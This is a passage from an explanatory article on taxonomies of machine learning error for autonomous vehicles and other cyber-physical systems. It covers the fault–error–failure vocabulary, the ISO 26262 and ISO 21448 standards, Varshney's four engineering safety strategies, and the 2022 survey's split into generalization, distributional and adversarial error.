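# Taxonomies of machine learning error for the safety of autonomous vehicles and other cyber-physical systems

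## How safety engineers and machine learning researchers define error

A taxonomy of machine learning error sorts the ways a learned component can go wrong, usually by where the mistake came from or by what engineers can do about it. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data rather than programmed. Manufacturers now build such components into cyber-physical systems such as cars, trains, drones and surgical robots, in which computation controls physical parts. A wrong output in one of these systems can injure someone, so developers and accident investigators need an orderly way to ask what caused it and what might have prevented it.

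The existing schemes draw on two professions that mean different things by "error". Safety engineers have classified the causes of computer failure for more than forty years, while machine learning researchers measure how often a model's answers are wrong.

A car with a camera behind its windscreen can illustrate the terms of both fields. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called "weights", turns each picture into a list of pedestrians and their positions. Planning software uses the list to decide whether the car should brake.

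### Fault, error and failure

The classical vocabulary goes back to a joint committee formed in 1980 by groups within the IEEE Computer Society and the International Federation for Information Processing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is its fullest statement and defines three linked terms. The definitions start from the service a system delivers, which is its behaviour as perceived by its user, who may be another machine. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

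Suppose that a team trained a pedestrian detector almost entirely on daytime images. The detector's weights then contain a fault, which lies dormant by day. One night a man in a dark coat steps off the kerb, and the image activates the fault. Wrong values spread through the network (the error), and the detector's final list of detections omits him. The detector has now failed, but the car has not yet failed. The missing entry is an external fault for the planning software and produces a new error in the plan. The failure reaches the outer boundary of the car only if the car drives on towards the man. The chain repeats at every level, because the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it.

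Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors never cause a failure. The system may contain redundancy, either deliberate (such as a radar that also detects the man) or accidental. Or the system may never use the faulty part of its state, because the car was already stopping for a red light or because the next picture, a fraction of a second later, yields a correct list that overwrites the wrong one.

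The definition calls a fault the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error but does not specify how far back to trace that cause. An investigator could name the weights, the collection of pictures, the manager who ordered the pictures, or a written requirement that omitted darkness. People can also dispute whether a failure occurred. Avižienis and colleagues define failures against what the system is intended to do, not against the document that describes it, so a detector can satisfy every written requirement and still fail. The event then reveals a fault in the specification, sometimes only through its consequences.

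### Classes of fault, and four means against them

An earlier version of the scheme, by Laprie, classified faults from five viewpoints. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) lists them as phenomenological cause, nature, phase of creation or occurrence, situation with respect to the system boundary, and persistence. The 2004 version has eight viewpoints, each with two classes. Here are the eight, with two invented faults of the pedestrian detector as examples.

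| Viewpoint | Classes | Too few night pictures in training | Mud on the camera lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | development or use | development | use |
| System boundary | internal or external | internal | external |
| Cause | natural or human-made | human-made | natural |
| Dimension | hardware or software | software | hardware |
| Objective | malicious or nonmalicious | nonmalicious | does not apply |
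| Intent | deliberate or nondeliberate | deliberate if the team knew and wanted to save money | does not apply |
| Capability | accident or incompetence | open to judgement | does not apply |
| Persistence | permanent or transient | permanent | transient |

Eight two-way choices allow 256 combinations. Avižienis and colleagues found 31 of them likely and accepted that there could be more. A "deliberate" fault can result from a bad decision made without ill will, typically a trade-off for the sake of cost or performance. People often recognise such a decision as a fault only after the system has behaved unacceptably. Deciding whether a fault was due to accident or incompetence may require a board of inquiry or a court.

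The malicious classes cover faults that attackers cause. If someone wears a printed pattern that makes the detector miss them, the pattern is a malicious external fault. It usually succeeds only because the system already had a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets an external one do harm.

Against all these faults Avižienis and colleagues set four means:

- Fault prevention keeps faults from entering the system, for instance through a collection plan that fixes a quota of night pictures.
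- Fault removal consists of checking the system, diagnosing what is wrong and correcting it, followed by another check that the correction did no damage. For a neural network that last check is a serious matter, since retraining on night pictures can shift the answers for daytime ones.
- Fault tolerance accepts that faults remain and aims to avoid failure anyway, by detecting errors and recovering from them.
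- Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will strike and with what consequences.

Fault tolerance depends heavily on the kind of fault the designer assumes. Two identical channels protect against random hardware failures, because both are unlikely to fail at once, but not against a design fault that the same input reliably activates. If one copy of a network misses a man in a dark coat, an identical copy will miss him too. Avižienis and colleagues prescribe separate designs for design faults like this. Even then, two quite different networks trained on the same daytime pictures could share the gap left by that data and fail together.

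Avižienis and colleagues argue for using the four together because none works perfectly. Removal is particularly weak for learned components because checking an output requires knowing what the right output would have been, a difficulty that software testers call the oracle problem. The specification generally provides this reference for ordinary software, but no one has written a specification that defines which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian.

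### The same words in a different order

Other authorities order the terms differently. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Vocabulary* (2017), a dictionary drawn largely from existing standards, gives three definitions of "error": a human action that produces an incorrect result, a difference between a computed value and the true one, and an erroneous state of the system. Its five definitions of "fault" allow an error to come either before or after a fault, since one defines a fault as the manifestation of an error in software and another as a defect that could result in an error.

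Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, chose the definition in which errors give rise to faults and recommended it to people who assess the risks of AI, while noting that the terms lack consistent meanings across standards and domains. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) uses the terms in yet another way. It defines a fault as the state of a component that does not meet some defined property, and an error usually becomes evident in the component's incorrect output.

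The disagreement is old and widespread. In *The landscape of software failure cause models*, Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016) collected 156 papers that classify the causes of software failure and found that they used "flaw", "error", "defect" and "bug" for what Avižienis and colleagues call a fault. Only 43 of the papers explicitly built on an earlier terminology, and those most often used a scheme for classifying defects in software development rather than the 2004 vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues.

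Most of the conflict is over which step in the same sequence of events to call "error". A person makes a mistake, such as not ordering training images taken at night. The mistake leaves a defect in the product, in this case in the model's weights. When the product runs, the defect produces a wrong state, which in turn produces wrong service. Those who put error before fault call the person's mistake the error, while Avižienis and colleagues call the wrong state the error. If someone merges records from both conventions and counts the "errors", the total mixes human mistakes with wrong states.

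### Error as an average

In machine learning, "error" is closest to the dictionary sense of a difference between a computed value and the true one. For example, a simplified detector might receive one small picture at a time and classify it as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". People have already given each picture in a collection the correct answer, called its label.

The distribution is the imagined source of every labelled picture the camera could deliver, with each kind as frequent as it really is: a great deal of empty asphalt, very few wheelchair users at dusk. Nobody can write it down. Researchers draw samples from it and divide them into two sets with no picture in common. They fit the weights on the training set and hold back the test set to check the result. For a model *h* and a set of *m* labelled pictures, the empirical error is

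$$E(h) = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_m}{m}$$

where $e_1$ is 1 if the model's answer to the first picture differs from the label and 0 if the two agree, $e_2$ does the same for the second picture, and so on. The whole expression is therefore the share of wrong answers. With 200 mistakes on 10,000 pictures it is 0.02. Empirical risk minimization means choosing, from all the models that a given design allows, the one with the lowest such error on the training set. (In practice training programs minimise a smoother quantity that stands in for the count.) What researchers really want is low error over the whole distribution. They cannot compute that, so they use the error on the test set as an estimate.

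The best-known taxonomy in the field builds on these definitions. It appears in the survey *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021; published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2022) and distinguishes three types of prediction error. The statistical sense of error is far from the engineering one. For Avižienis and colleagues, an error is a particular wrong state at a particular time, with a cause that someone may be able to find. In machine learning, error is a rate, and Mohseni and colleagues point out that learned models typically keep some residual error on the test set.

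An average can also hide the cases that matter for safety. The formula gives a missed child the same weight as a letterbox mistaken for a pedestrian. If 100 of the 10,000 test pictures show pedestrians at night and the detector misses all of them, the empirical error rises by only one percentage point.

The estimate also depends on the quality of the test set. Mohseni and colleagues cite a finding that the fixed test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, represents the visual world too poorly to rank the best image classifiers reliably. They also cite a finding that careless data collection can systematically bias a training set away from the intended task. Labels substitute for the missing specification, so a model that reproduces a wrong label is scored as correct.

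### Component and system, safety and security

A low error rate is a property of the detector, whereas safety is a property of the whole car. Mohseni and colleagues distinguish the two by using "dependability" for a model's ability to minimise prediction error at the time of use. Avižienis and colleagues use the word much more broadly, for whole systems, and count safety among its attributes, along with availability, reliability, integrity and maintainability. A car with a flawless detector may still be dangerous, for example if it brakes so violently for every pedestrian that the lorry behind runs into it. A mediocre detector may do little harm in a shuttle that never exceeds walking pace.

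Safety engineers therefore start from hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that can lead to harm, and assess risk, which combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. Khlaaf stresses that a system can create a hazard while doing exactly what its designers asked. In her example, an automated car has a functional requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

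Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile agents in its surroundings. Fog that hides a pedestrian is a safety problem and a pattern printed to fool the camera is a security problem, although either could lead the vehicle to hit someone. Mohseni and colleagues observe that many machine learning papers use "safety" to mean resistance to deliberate attack, which is security in Khlaaf's sense.

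### Two standards for road vehicles

The car industry has divided the subject between two international standards. ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunction. Its current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) and the parts that follow it, applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO excludes fire, electric shock, radiation and similar hazards unless malfunctioning behaviour of those systems directly causes them. The standard covers cases in which a failing memory chip corrupts the detector's stored weights, or the software that prepares the pictures crashes. In the first edition, since withdrawn, ISO (2011) stated that the standard did not address nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken.

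ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with harm that occurs without a malfunction. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits of performance. The man in the dark coat is the typical case, because the camera, chip and software all work as built and the detector still misses him. ISO aimed the 2019 forerunner at functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms for awareness of the surroundings, and excluded faults that ISO 26262 already covers. ISO has listed the 2022 edition for revision since October 2025.

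In the 2004 vocabulary, the gap in the detector's weights is a fault, but ISO 21448 avoids that word. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that the standard does so because insufficiencies call for different measures from those in ISO 26262, but objects that companies must then work to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. Some events also fit neither standard well. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) starts with robotaxis in San Francisco that got in the way of emergency crews, often without moving dangerously, and argues that the definitions of safety in both standards need updating.

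### What a taxonomy sorts by, and how to judge it

Avižienis and colleagues sort by cause, consequence and remedy. Their fault classes sort by cause, and their four means sort by remedy. Their severity levels sort failures by consequence, from minor ones, whose harm is about as great as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic ones, whose harm is far greater. The same missed pedestrian thus appears as a development fault, a catastrophic failure and a case for fault tolerance. None of these classifications follows from the others. The same gap in the training images can kill someone one night and go unnoticed the next, and a team could respond to it with more images, a second sensor or a rule against driving after dark. A scheme that sorts by cause is more useful to the person who must repair the detector than to someone who must decide whether the car may stay on the road tonight.

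Whatever principle a taxonomy uses, its categories should not overlap, but this is hard to achieve. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies faults in the sensors a car uses to observe its surroundings. It sorts them by root cause and assigns hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262 and environmental faults, such as dirt on a radar cover, to ISO 21448. But it needs a further category for combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture in, and it notes that a sensor that drifts out of calibration with age may fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis.

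The categories should also cover every case. An "other" category technically ensures this but gives engineers no useful information, so a better sign of coverage is that few cases end up there.

Finally, different people should put the same case in the same category. Taxonomists can test this directly, and Feinbube and colleagues report a rare example. Two of them independently tagged the 156 papers in their collection by whether each modelled faults, errors, failures or the conditions that activate faults. Their tags differed for 73 papers, nearly half. These disagreements were only partial, since a paper could carry several tags and the two readers always had at least one in common. Often one had added a tag that the other left off. They settled the differences in a joint session. But both were co-authors applying their own study's categories to written abstracts. Investigators from a carmaker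 and a regulator, sorting a crash with categories from someone else's paper, would probably disagree more at first.

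## Four engineering safety strategies applied to machine learning, 2016 to 2019

The 2022 survey by Mohseni and colleagues derives from a scheme that sorts by remedy and takes its categories from older branches of engineering. Möller and Hansson's *Principles of engineering safety* (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and grouped them under four headings: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) applied these headings to learned models. Varshney and Alemzadeh's *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) then extended the argument to surgical robots and self-driving cars.

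### Safety as less risk and less uncertainty

Varshney counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost to people exceeds some threshold, so a news website that puts the wrong story on top has no safety problem. Risk is the expected cost of harm, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities that more knowledge could in principle remove, though that knowledge may be impractical to gather. Varshney defines safety as reducing or minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events.

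The second half of the definition comes from the philosophy of engineering. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) contrasts a roulette player, who knows the odds, with someone who has to choose between two dinner parties without knowing the odds of enjoying either. He also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis gives a tiny probability of sinking, and lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

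Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists would express all uncertainty as probability. On their view, an engineer could estimate the chance that a risk calculation is wrong and add it to the risk. Hansson doubts that anyone can accurately adjust a calculation for the chance that it is wrong, and he points out that engineers cannot assign meaningful probabilities to unforeseen kinds of failure.

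### What the average loss leaves out

Empirical risk minimization handles the first half of the definition well, because it aims for a low average loss over the whole distribution:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X), Y)]$$

Here $X$ is a picture, $Y$ is its label and $L$ is a loss function, which measures how far the prediction of model $h$ is from the label. Varshney says this method reduces the probability of expected harms, but gives three reasons why it does not reduce uncertainty.

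The training examples may come from a different distribution than the data the system receives in use. Statisticians can correct for some mismatches, but not if they cannot determine which distribution their samples came from.

A training set drawn from the right distribution can still have no examples from large parts of the input space, because those parts are improbable. In those parts, the model's answers depend entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions its designers built in when they chose the type of model. Two detectors that agree on every ordinary street scene can therefore disagree about a man carrying a mattress on his head, and the training data cannot show which is right.

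The last reason is that a model may be used on only a few cases after training, whereas statistical theory guarantees that averages approach their expected values over many cases. Suppose that testing correctly puts a diagnostic model's error rate at 2%, and that each of many clinics uses the model on ten patients. About 18% of the clinics will see at least one mistake, which gives them an error rate of at least 10%.

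Varshney also objects that the loss function usually compares only the prediction with the label, while the harm a mistake does to people may depend on the input too, for example on how close a missed pedestrian is to the car.

Varshney sorts applications into two types on these grounds. Type A covers consequential decisions about people, such as medical diagnosis, loans and prison sentences, where representative data are often lacking and a system may make only a few predictions. Type B covers low-stakes work at large scale, such as choosing how far to compress a video stream, where minimising average loss is enough. Cars share features of both types. Their stakes are as high as in Type A, but a fleet's cameras produce images at the scale of Type B, so having few predictions is less of a problem than it is for a clinic. Sparse data are still a serious problem. Varshney and Alemzadeh, who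 replaced the two types with cyber-physical systems, decision sciences and data products, say that cyber-physical systems have so many possible outcomes that training samples cannot cover them even mildly well.

### Inherently safe design

An inherently safe design excludes a hazard instead of controlling it. Varshney's example is an airship filled with a gas other than hydrogen, rather than a hydrogen airship with equipment to prevent ignition. For machine learning, he proposes using models that people can read and leaving out input variables that have no causal connection with the outcome. Either measure may lower accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. Varshney accepts this loss because the model is then less likely to depend on a quirk of the training set that will be absent in use.

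Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an IBM team that was predicting which employees would resign within six months. The team insisted on readable rules, which showed that some of the predictive variables reflected contracts binding staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. That pattern would not hold in future. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count an explanation added afterwards to an unreadable model as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses to make its predictions.

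The airship analogy is loose, because a readable model helps only if a reader notices the bad rule, whereas removing hydrogen removes the fire hazard regardless. This approach is also hard to apply to cameras, because no engineer can go through the pixels and remove those without a causal role. Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design of this kind.

### Safety reserves

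Engineers build structures stronger than they expect to need. With a safety factor of 2, a bridge can carry twice the greatest expected load. A safety margin is a difference instead of a ratio, like the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft.

To carry this over, Varshney uses the symbol $\theta$ for whatever the designer does not know about the conditions of use. $R(h,\theta)$ is the risk of model $h$ under condition $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the risk of the best model one could have chosen had one known $\theta$ in advance. The designer then looks for a model that keeps one of these two quantities small:

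$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

The first is the worst-case ratio, which corresponds to a safety factor, and the second is the worst-case difference, which corresponds to a safety margin. Invented figures for two pedestrian detectors illustrate both, with weather as the unknown condition.

| | Risk in clear weather | Risk in fog | Worst-case ratio | Worst-case difference |
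|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 0.01 | 0.10 | | |
| Detector A | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Detector B | 0.03 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.02 |

Detector A scores better on the ratio, and detector B on the difference. A ratio magnifies small shortfalls where the best achievable risk is tiny, so two extra mistakes in a hundred on a clear day count heavily against B. Most people would probably prefer B for a car in fog. If fog were rare, A would do better on the ordinary average.

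Varshney suggests using such formulas when designers do not know how common each class is or where in the input space the few real cases will fall, or when some labels are wrong. He writes that if doctors will use a model on only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more than its average error. He also treats fairness as a kind of safety factor. Varshney and Alemzadeh's version limits a protected group's risk of harm to, for example, 5/4 of the risk for everyone else.

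Both formulas differ from a safety factor in structural engineering. They compare a model with the best achievable one, so a detector could have a ratio of 1 in fog and still miss one pedestrian in ten. The designer must also specify which conditions $\theta$ can stand for, and a maximum over those conditions does not protect against any that were left out. Hansson explains that structural safety factors are partly meant to compensate for unknown failure mechanisms and for human error in the design.

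### Safe fail

A safe-fail system remains safe when it stops working. Examples include fuses, safety valves on boilers, and the dead man's switch that stops a train if the driver lets go. The machine learning equivalent is the reject option, in which the program returns no prediction when confidence is low and a person typically examines the case.

This requires a usable measure of confidence. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and the border between two regions is the decision boundary. Programs commonly treat inputs near the boundary as doubtful and distant ones as certain. This is reasonable where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary then runs through the area where the classes overlap, and nearby inputs are ambiguous. Where there are no examples, only the inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into the learning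 method, determines where the boundary lies. A very strange input can then lie far from the boundary and receive a confident answer that no evidence supports.

Varshney therefore advises against using distance as the trigger in sparse regions and recommends having a person inspect every rare combination of features. In the IBM project, one such case was an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion and resembled nobody else in the data. Manual inspection takes time, and Varshney and Alemzadeh concede that a system working in milliseconds can use only something like a dead man's switch, which stops operation "in a reasonable manner". For a car, a reasonable manner depends on the surrounding traffic, since stopping dead in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

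### Procedural safeguards

The fourth strategy covers measures outside the system's core function, such as audits, training and warning notices. Varshney proposes software interfaces that guide non-specialists in choosing training data and setting up evaluations, since subtle mistakes at those stages can cause harm later. He also recommends publishing both source code and data so that outsiders can look for hazards, since a learned model's behaviour depends as much on its data as on its code.

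Varshney calls his examples neither comprehensive nor fully developed. They omit one of the four practices in Hansson's earlier list, which is to use a chain of independent barriers so that each still works if the one before it fails. The omission is notable for cars because engineers commonly combine cameras with radar.

### Surgical robots and self-driving cars

Surgical robots show how the strategies might apply to a physical system. The robot's control system translates a surgeon's hand movements at a console into movements of small instruments inside the patient. Researchers have used machine learning to classify surgical motions and to automate parts of repetitive tasks such as suturing. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that the training data often come from well-trained surgeons performing a few elementary tasks, and may not represent the variety of a real operation.

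Nobody could list every possible outcome of robotic surgery and quantify its harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose using past incidents to estimate the harm, and rely on an earlier analysis of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues' *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016). That analysis covered 2000 to 2013, and a later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, gives its main figures. There were 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, over an estimated 1.75 million procedures. In 10.4% of the reported events, the team interrupted the operation to restart the system, switch to a non-robotic technique, reschedule, or do some combination of these. Surgeons controlled these robots directly, and system or software errors made up only 5% of the reports. The figures therefore provide little evidence about learned components,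 but they show what fallback involves in an operating theatre.

Varshney and Alemzadeh find an example of each strategy in surgery. They classify switching to a non-robotic technique as safe fail, planning an operation to tolerate uncertainty in the task as a safety reserve, and simulating rare hazards in a virtual environment as a procedural safeguard. Their example of inherently safe design is a surgeon watching and updating a robot's suturing plan as the tissue moves. They classify it this way because the plan is interpretable, but another reader could easily call it safe fail, since a person steps in when the automation goes wrong. The four categories therefore do not fully meet the test that different people should classify the same case the same way.

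Varshney and Alemzadeh name noisy sensors, the limits of computer vision and unexpected changes on the road as sources of uncertainty for self-driving cars. They mention fail-safes that switch to a backup system or return control to the driver when the software detects a failure or its confidence in a prediction is low.

### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Varshney worked from general principles, while other researchers asked how a learned component would fare under the car industry's existing rules for malfunctions. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined Part 6 of the standard, which governs software development. Part 6 lists 75 techniques and rates each as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the function's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest risk) to D (highest risk).

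Salay and colleagues assumed that engineers would use machine learning only for individual software units and would connect those units with ordinary code. They therefore charted only the 34 techniques that apply to units, in three groups:

- Some techniques apply unchanged. Fault injection is one, because testers can break links in a neural network or change its weights at random and observe the result.
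- Some need adapting. A walk-through, in which reviewers read the program step by step, cannot work directly on a network that nobody can read.
- Some do not apply at all because they concern program code. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a network.

On average over the four levels, about 40% of the techniques fell into the last group. The share was roughly the same whether Salay and colleagues counted all 34 techniques, only those with some recommendation, or only the highly recommended ones. Out of 34 techniques, 40% is about 14, and the percentage does not apply to the full list of 75.

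The percentage also gives every technique equal weight, although losing the ability to read a program matters far more than losing a rule about variable names. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state the intent of each technique, such as making an implementation clearer, so that developers can find an equivalent for neural networks. In *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) used the same data and noted that 27 of the 34 techniques are highly recommended at level D, and that seven of those 27 need adapting. They asked two functional safety experts how to adapt them. One conclusion was that requirements should move from the finished network to its design and training. Another was that full coverage of a network's program branches is less informative than how strongly its output changes when the input changes slightly.

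A follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki's *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), examined which property of learned models makes methods unusable. It listed 83 methods and gave highly recommended ones twice the weight of recommended ones. If people can read a component but it has no specification, 50% of the weighted verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. If the component has a specification but is unreadable, the figures are 26% and 97%. Salay and Czarnecki scored the two obstacles separately, but a neural network that detects pedestrians has both.

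Salay and colleagues also noted that a bad training set or learning algorithm is a fault that ordinary programs do not have. The resulting failure is still an incorrect output for some input, as in most software, so they saw no need for a new kind of failure analysis. If they are right, a taxonomy specific to machine learning is most useful for classifying the causes of failures.

Their recommendations included partial specifications, such as a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which can filter out some false detections. For high-risk functions, they doubted that better training data alone could ever make the error rate acceptably low. They wanted the standard to require fault tolerance, for example through several pedestrian recognisers built from different models and training sets. Disagreement between the recognisers would signal a possible mistake. This redundancy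 supplies the independent barriers missing from Varshney's examples.

### Five gaps between the standards and machine learning

Researchers at NVIDIA and Texas A&M University joined these two lines of work in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020), first circulated in 2019. They used Varshney's four strategies to organise techniques for cars. They began with five gaps between the two automotive standards and what machine learning can deliver. The last column shows which strategy they placed the research on each gap under.

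| Gap | Practice for ordinary software | Difficulty with a neural network | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design specification | Engineers document and review what the software should do | The network learns its task from examples, so engineers cannot set specific safety constraints | Inherently safe design |
| Implementation transparency | Reviewers trace requirements through to the design | The network has too many weights for anyone to inspect | Inherently safe design |
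| Testing and verification | Tests cover the statements and branches of the code | Formal proof of correctness is computationally very hard | Inherently safe design |
| Performance and robustness | Engineers reduce performance limits until the remaining risk is acceptable | Error on the road can exceed error on the test set | Safety margin |
| Run-time monitoring | Rules detect crashes, hardware errors and departures from the intended conditions of use | A wrong prediction breaks no such rule and may come with high confidence | Safe fail |

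Three of the five gaps thus concern inherently safe design, and because research on them was unfinished, Mohseni and colleagues thought inherently safe AI was far off. They did see partial progress. One visualisation method showed that a network trained to steer a car had learned to use lane markings, road edges and parked vehicles. But nobody had proved that such explanations were complete, and designers used them to improve networks and training, not to support a safety assessment. Formal verification worked for small models with simple sensor data but became very hard for deep networks with high-dimensional inputs. Mohseni and colleagues therefore concentrated on safe fail and safety margins, which an engineer can apply to a network without fully understanding it.

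For Varshney, the first strategy meant using readable models and causal variables, but in the 2020 paper it covers specification, transparency and formal verification, and no longer includes causality.

### Techniques for safe fail and safety margins

Under safe fail, Mohseni and colleagues placed three types of run-time error detector, while admitting that they overlap:

- Uncertainty estimation measures how far a prediction can be trusted. An engineer can train several networks and compare their answers, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and see how much the answers vary. The second method needed 128 runs per estimate in one steering system, which is a heavy burden for a computer in a moving car.
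- In-distribution error detection looks for mistakes on familiar kinds of input. Selective classification, a form of the reject option, gives fewer answers in exchange for a lower error rate. Mohseni and two colleagues had also trained a second network to predict the errors of a steering network, partly from maps of the image areas that most influenced the steering.
- Out-of-distribution error detection looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as an unusual road sign. One method adds extra "reject" outputs to a network and trains them on unlabelled pictures from elsewhere.

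The last type addresses Varshney's objection to relying on distance from the decision boundary. Mohseni and colleagues cite a finding that networks built from a common type of unit can give arbitrarily high confidence as inputs move further from the training data. A detector that flags only low-confidence predictions will miss these inputs.

Detecting an error makes the car safe only if a safe response follows. Mohseni and colleagues propose warning the driver to take over. Salay and colleagues had already pointed out that drivers who overestimate the automation may stop monitoring it and may lose some of the skill they need to intervene. The plan also cannot work in a car without a driver.

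Mohseni and colleagues classed techniques for making a model more robust as safety margins. Some help the model cope with a change of domain, such as a new city or season. In one of their experiments, which used drone images, extra branches of a network tried to predict the weather, altitude and camera angle from its features, and training favoured features that made these predictions fail. The resulting detector coped better than a standard one with changes in these conditions. Other techniques protect against corrupted images, for example by training on pictures with random patches erased or textures altered.

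They define the safety margin as the difference between a model's performance on its training set and its performance in the open world. This difference should be small, whereas a bridge's safety margin should be large. The definition also differs from Varshney's formula, which compares a model with the best achievable one under the same conditions. A detector that performs equally badly in training and on the road would still be dangerous, even though the difference would be zero.

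Mohseni and colleagues mention procedural safeguards only in their discussion of future work, where they suggest showing drivers how uncertain the car's predictions are. They also discuss adversarial attacks there, as a security matter, even though some of the same detection and robustness techniques apply. Their 2022 survey, written with a partly different team, lists three strategies and omits procedural safeguards.

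## The 2022 survey's three types of prediction error

In their 2022 survey, Mohseni and colleagues sort a model's wrong predictions by source before they discuss remedies. Generalization error occurs on data like the model's training data. Distributional error is the extra error that occurs when the data differ from the training data. Adversarial error occurs when someone alters the input on purpose to cause it. All three types describe how dependable a component is, so they don't indicate whether a mistake will hurt anyone.

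### Generalization error

Take a model $h$, a picture $x$ with its label $y$, and the distribution $D$ that supplied the training pictures. The generalization error is the probability that $h$ gives a wrong answer on a picture drawn at random from $D$:

$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbb{1}_{h(x)\neq y}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}_{h(x)\neq y}$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its expected value is the long-run share of wrong answers. This expected value is Varshney's average loss when every mistake has a loss of 1.

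The usual estimate of $R(h)$ is the empirical error on a test set, $\hat{R}(h) = k/m$, where $k$ is the number of wrong answers on $m$ labelled pictures. The estimate is reliable if the test pictures are independent draws from $D$. If the true error is 2% and the test set has 10,000 such pictures, the estimate will fall between about 1.7% and 2.3% in 95 tests out of 100. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so 10,000 of them carry much less information than 10,000 separate street scenes.

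Mohseni and colleagues list several influences on generalization error, including uneven numbers of examples per class, wrong labels, the training method, and the model's capacity (how complicated a pattern it can represent).

In their 2020 paper on autonomous vehicles, Mohseni and colleagues used "generalization error" differently, for the gap between a model's error on its training set and its error on its test set. A detector with errors of 0.5% in training and 2% in testing has a generalization error of 1.5 percentage points under that definition and 2% under the later one. But a detector that is wrong on 20% of the pictures in both sets has a generalization error of zero under the 2020 definition and 20% under the later one. Anyone comparing figures from the two papers needs to check which definition applies.

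The 2020 paper also used "operational error" for a model's error rate in open-world use. The 2022 survey keeps that term in its background section but does not make it one of the three types. If nobody attacks the model, operational error is the sum of generalization error and distributional error.

### Distributional error and its three roots

The test set gives a fair estimate only if the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Mohseni and colleagues define distributional error as the increase in a model's generalization error when this assumption fails. Write $S$ for the source of the training data and $T$ for the target, meaning the conditions of use. Then

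$$\text{distributional error} = R_T(h) - R_S(h), \qquad \text{where } p_S(x,y) \neq p_T(x,y)$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the joint distribution, which gives the frequency of each picture together with each label. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

$$p(x,y) = p(y\mid x)\,p(x) = p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

In the first split, $p(x)$ is how often each picture occurs and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of a label given the picture. In the second, $p(y)$ is how often each label occurs and $p(x\mid y)$ describes what pictures with that label look like. Mohseni and colleagues name three common causes of distributional error, two of which correspond to a change in one factor while the other stays fixed.

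| Root | What changes | What stays the same | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$ | $p_S(y\mid x) = p_T(y\mid x)$ | Weather, lighting, seasons, image compression |
| Label distribution shift | $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$ | $p_S(x\mid y) = p_T(x\mid y)$ | More pneumonia in winter than in summer |
| Out-of-distribution samples | Inputs share no meaningful content with the training data | No condition given | A character outside the set a handwriting reader learned |

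A covariate is an input variable. Under covariate shift, a detector receives images of a kind that was rare or absent in its training data, such as people in fog, but the correct labels do not change.

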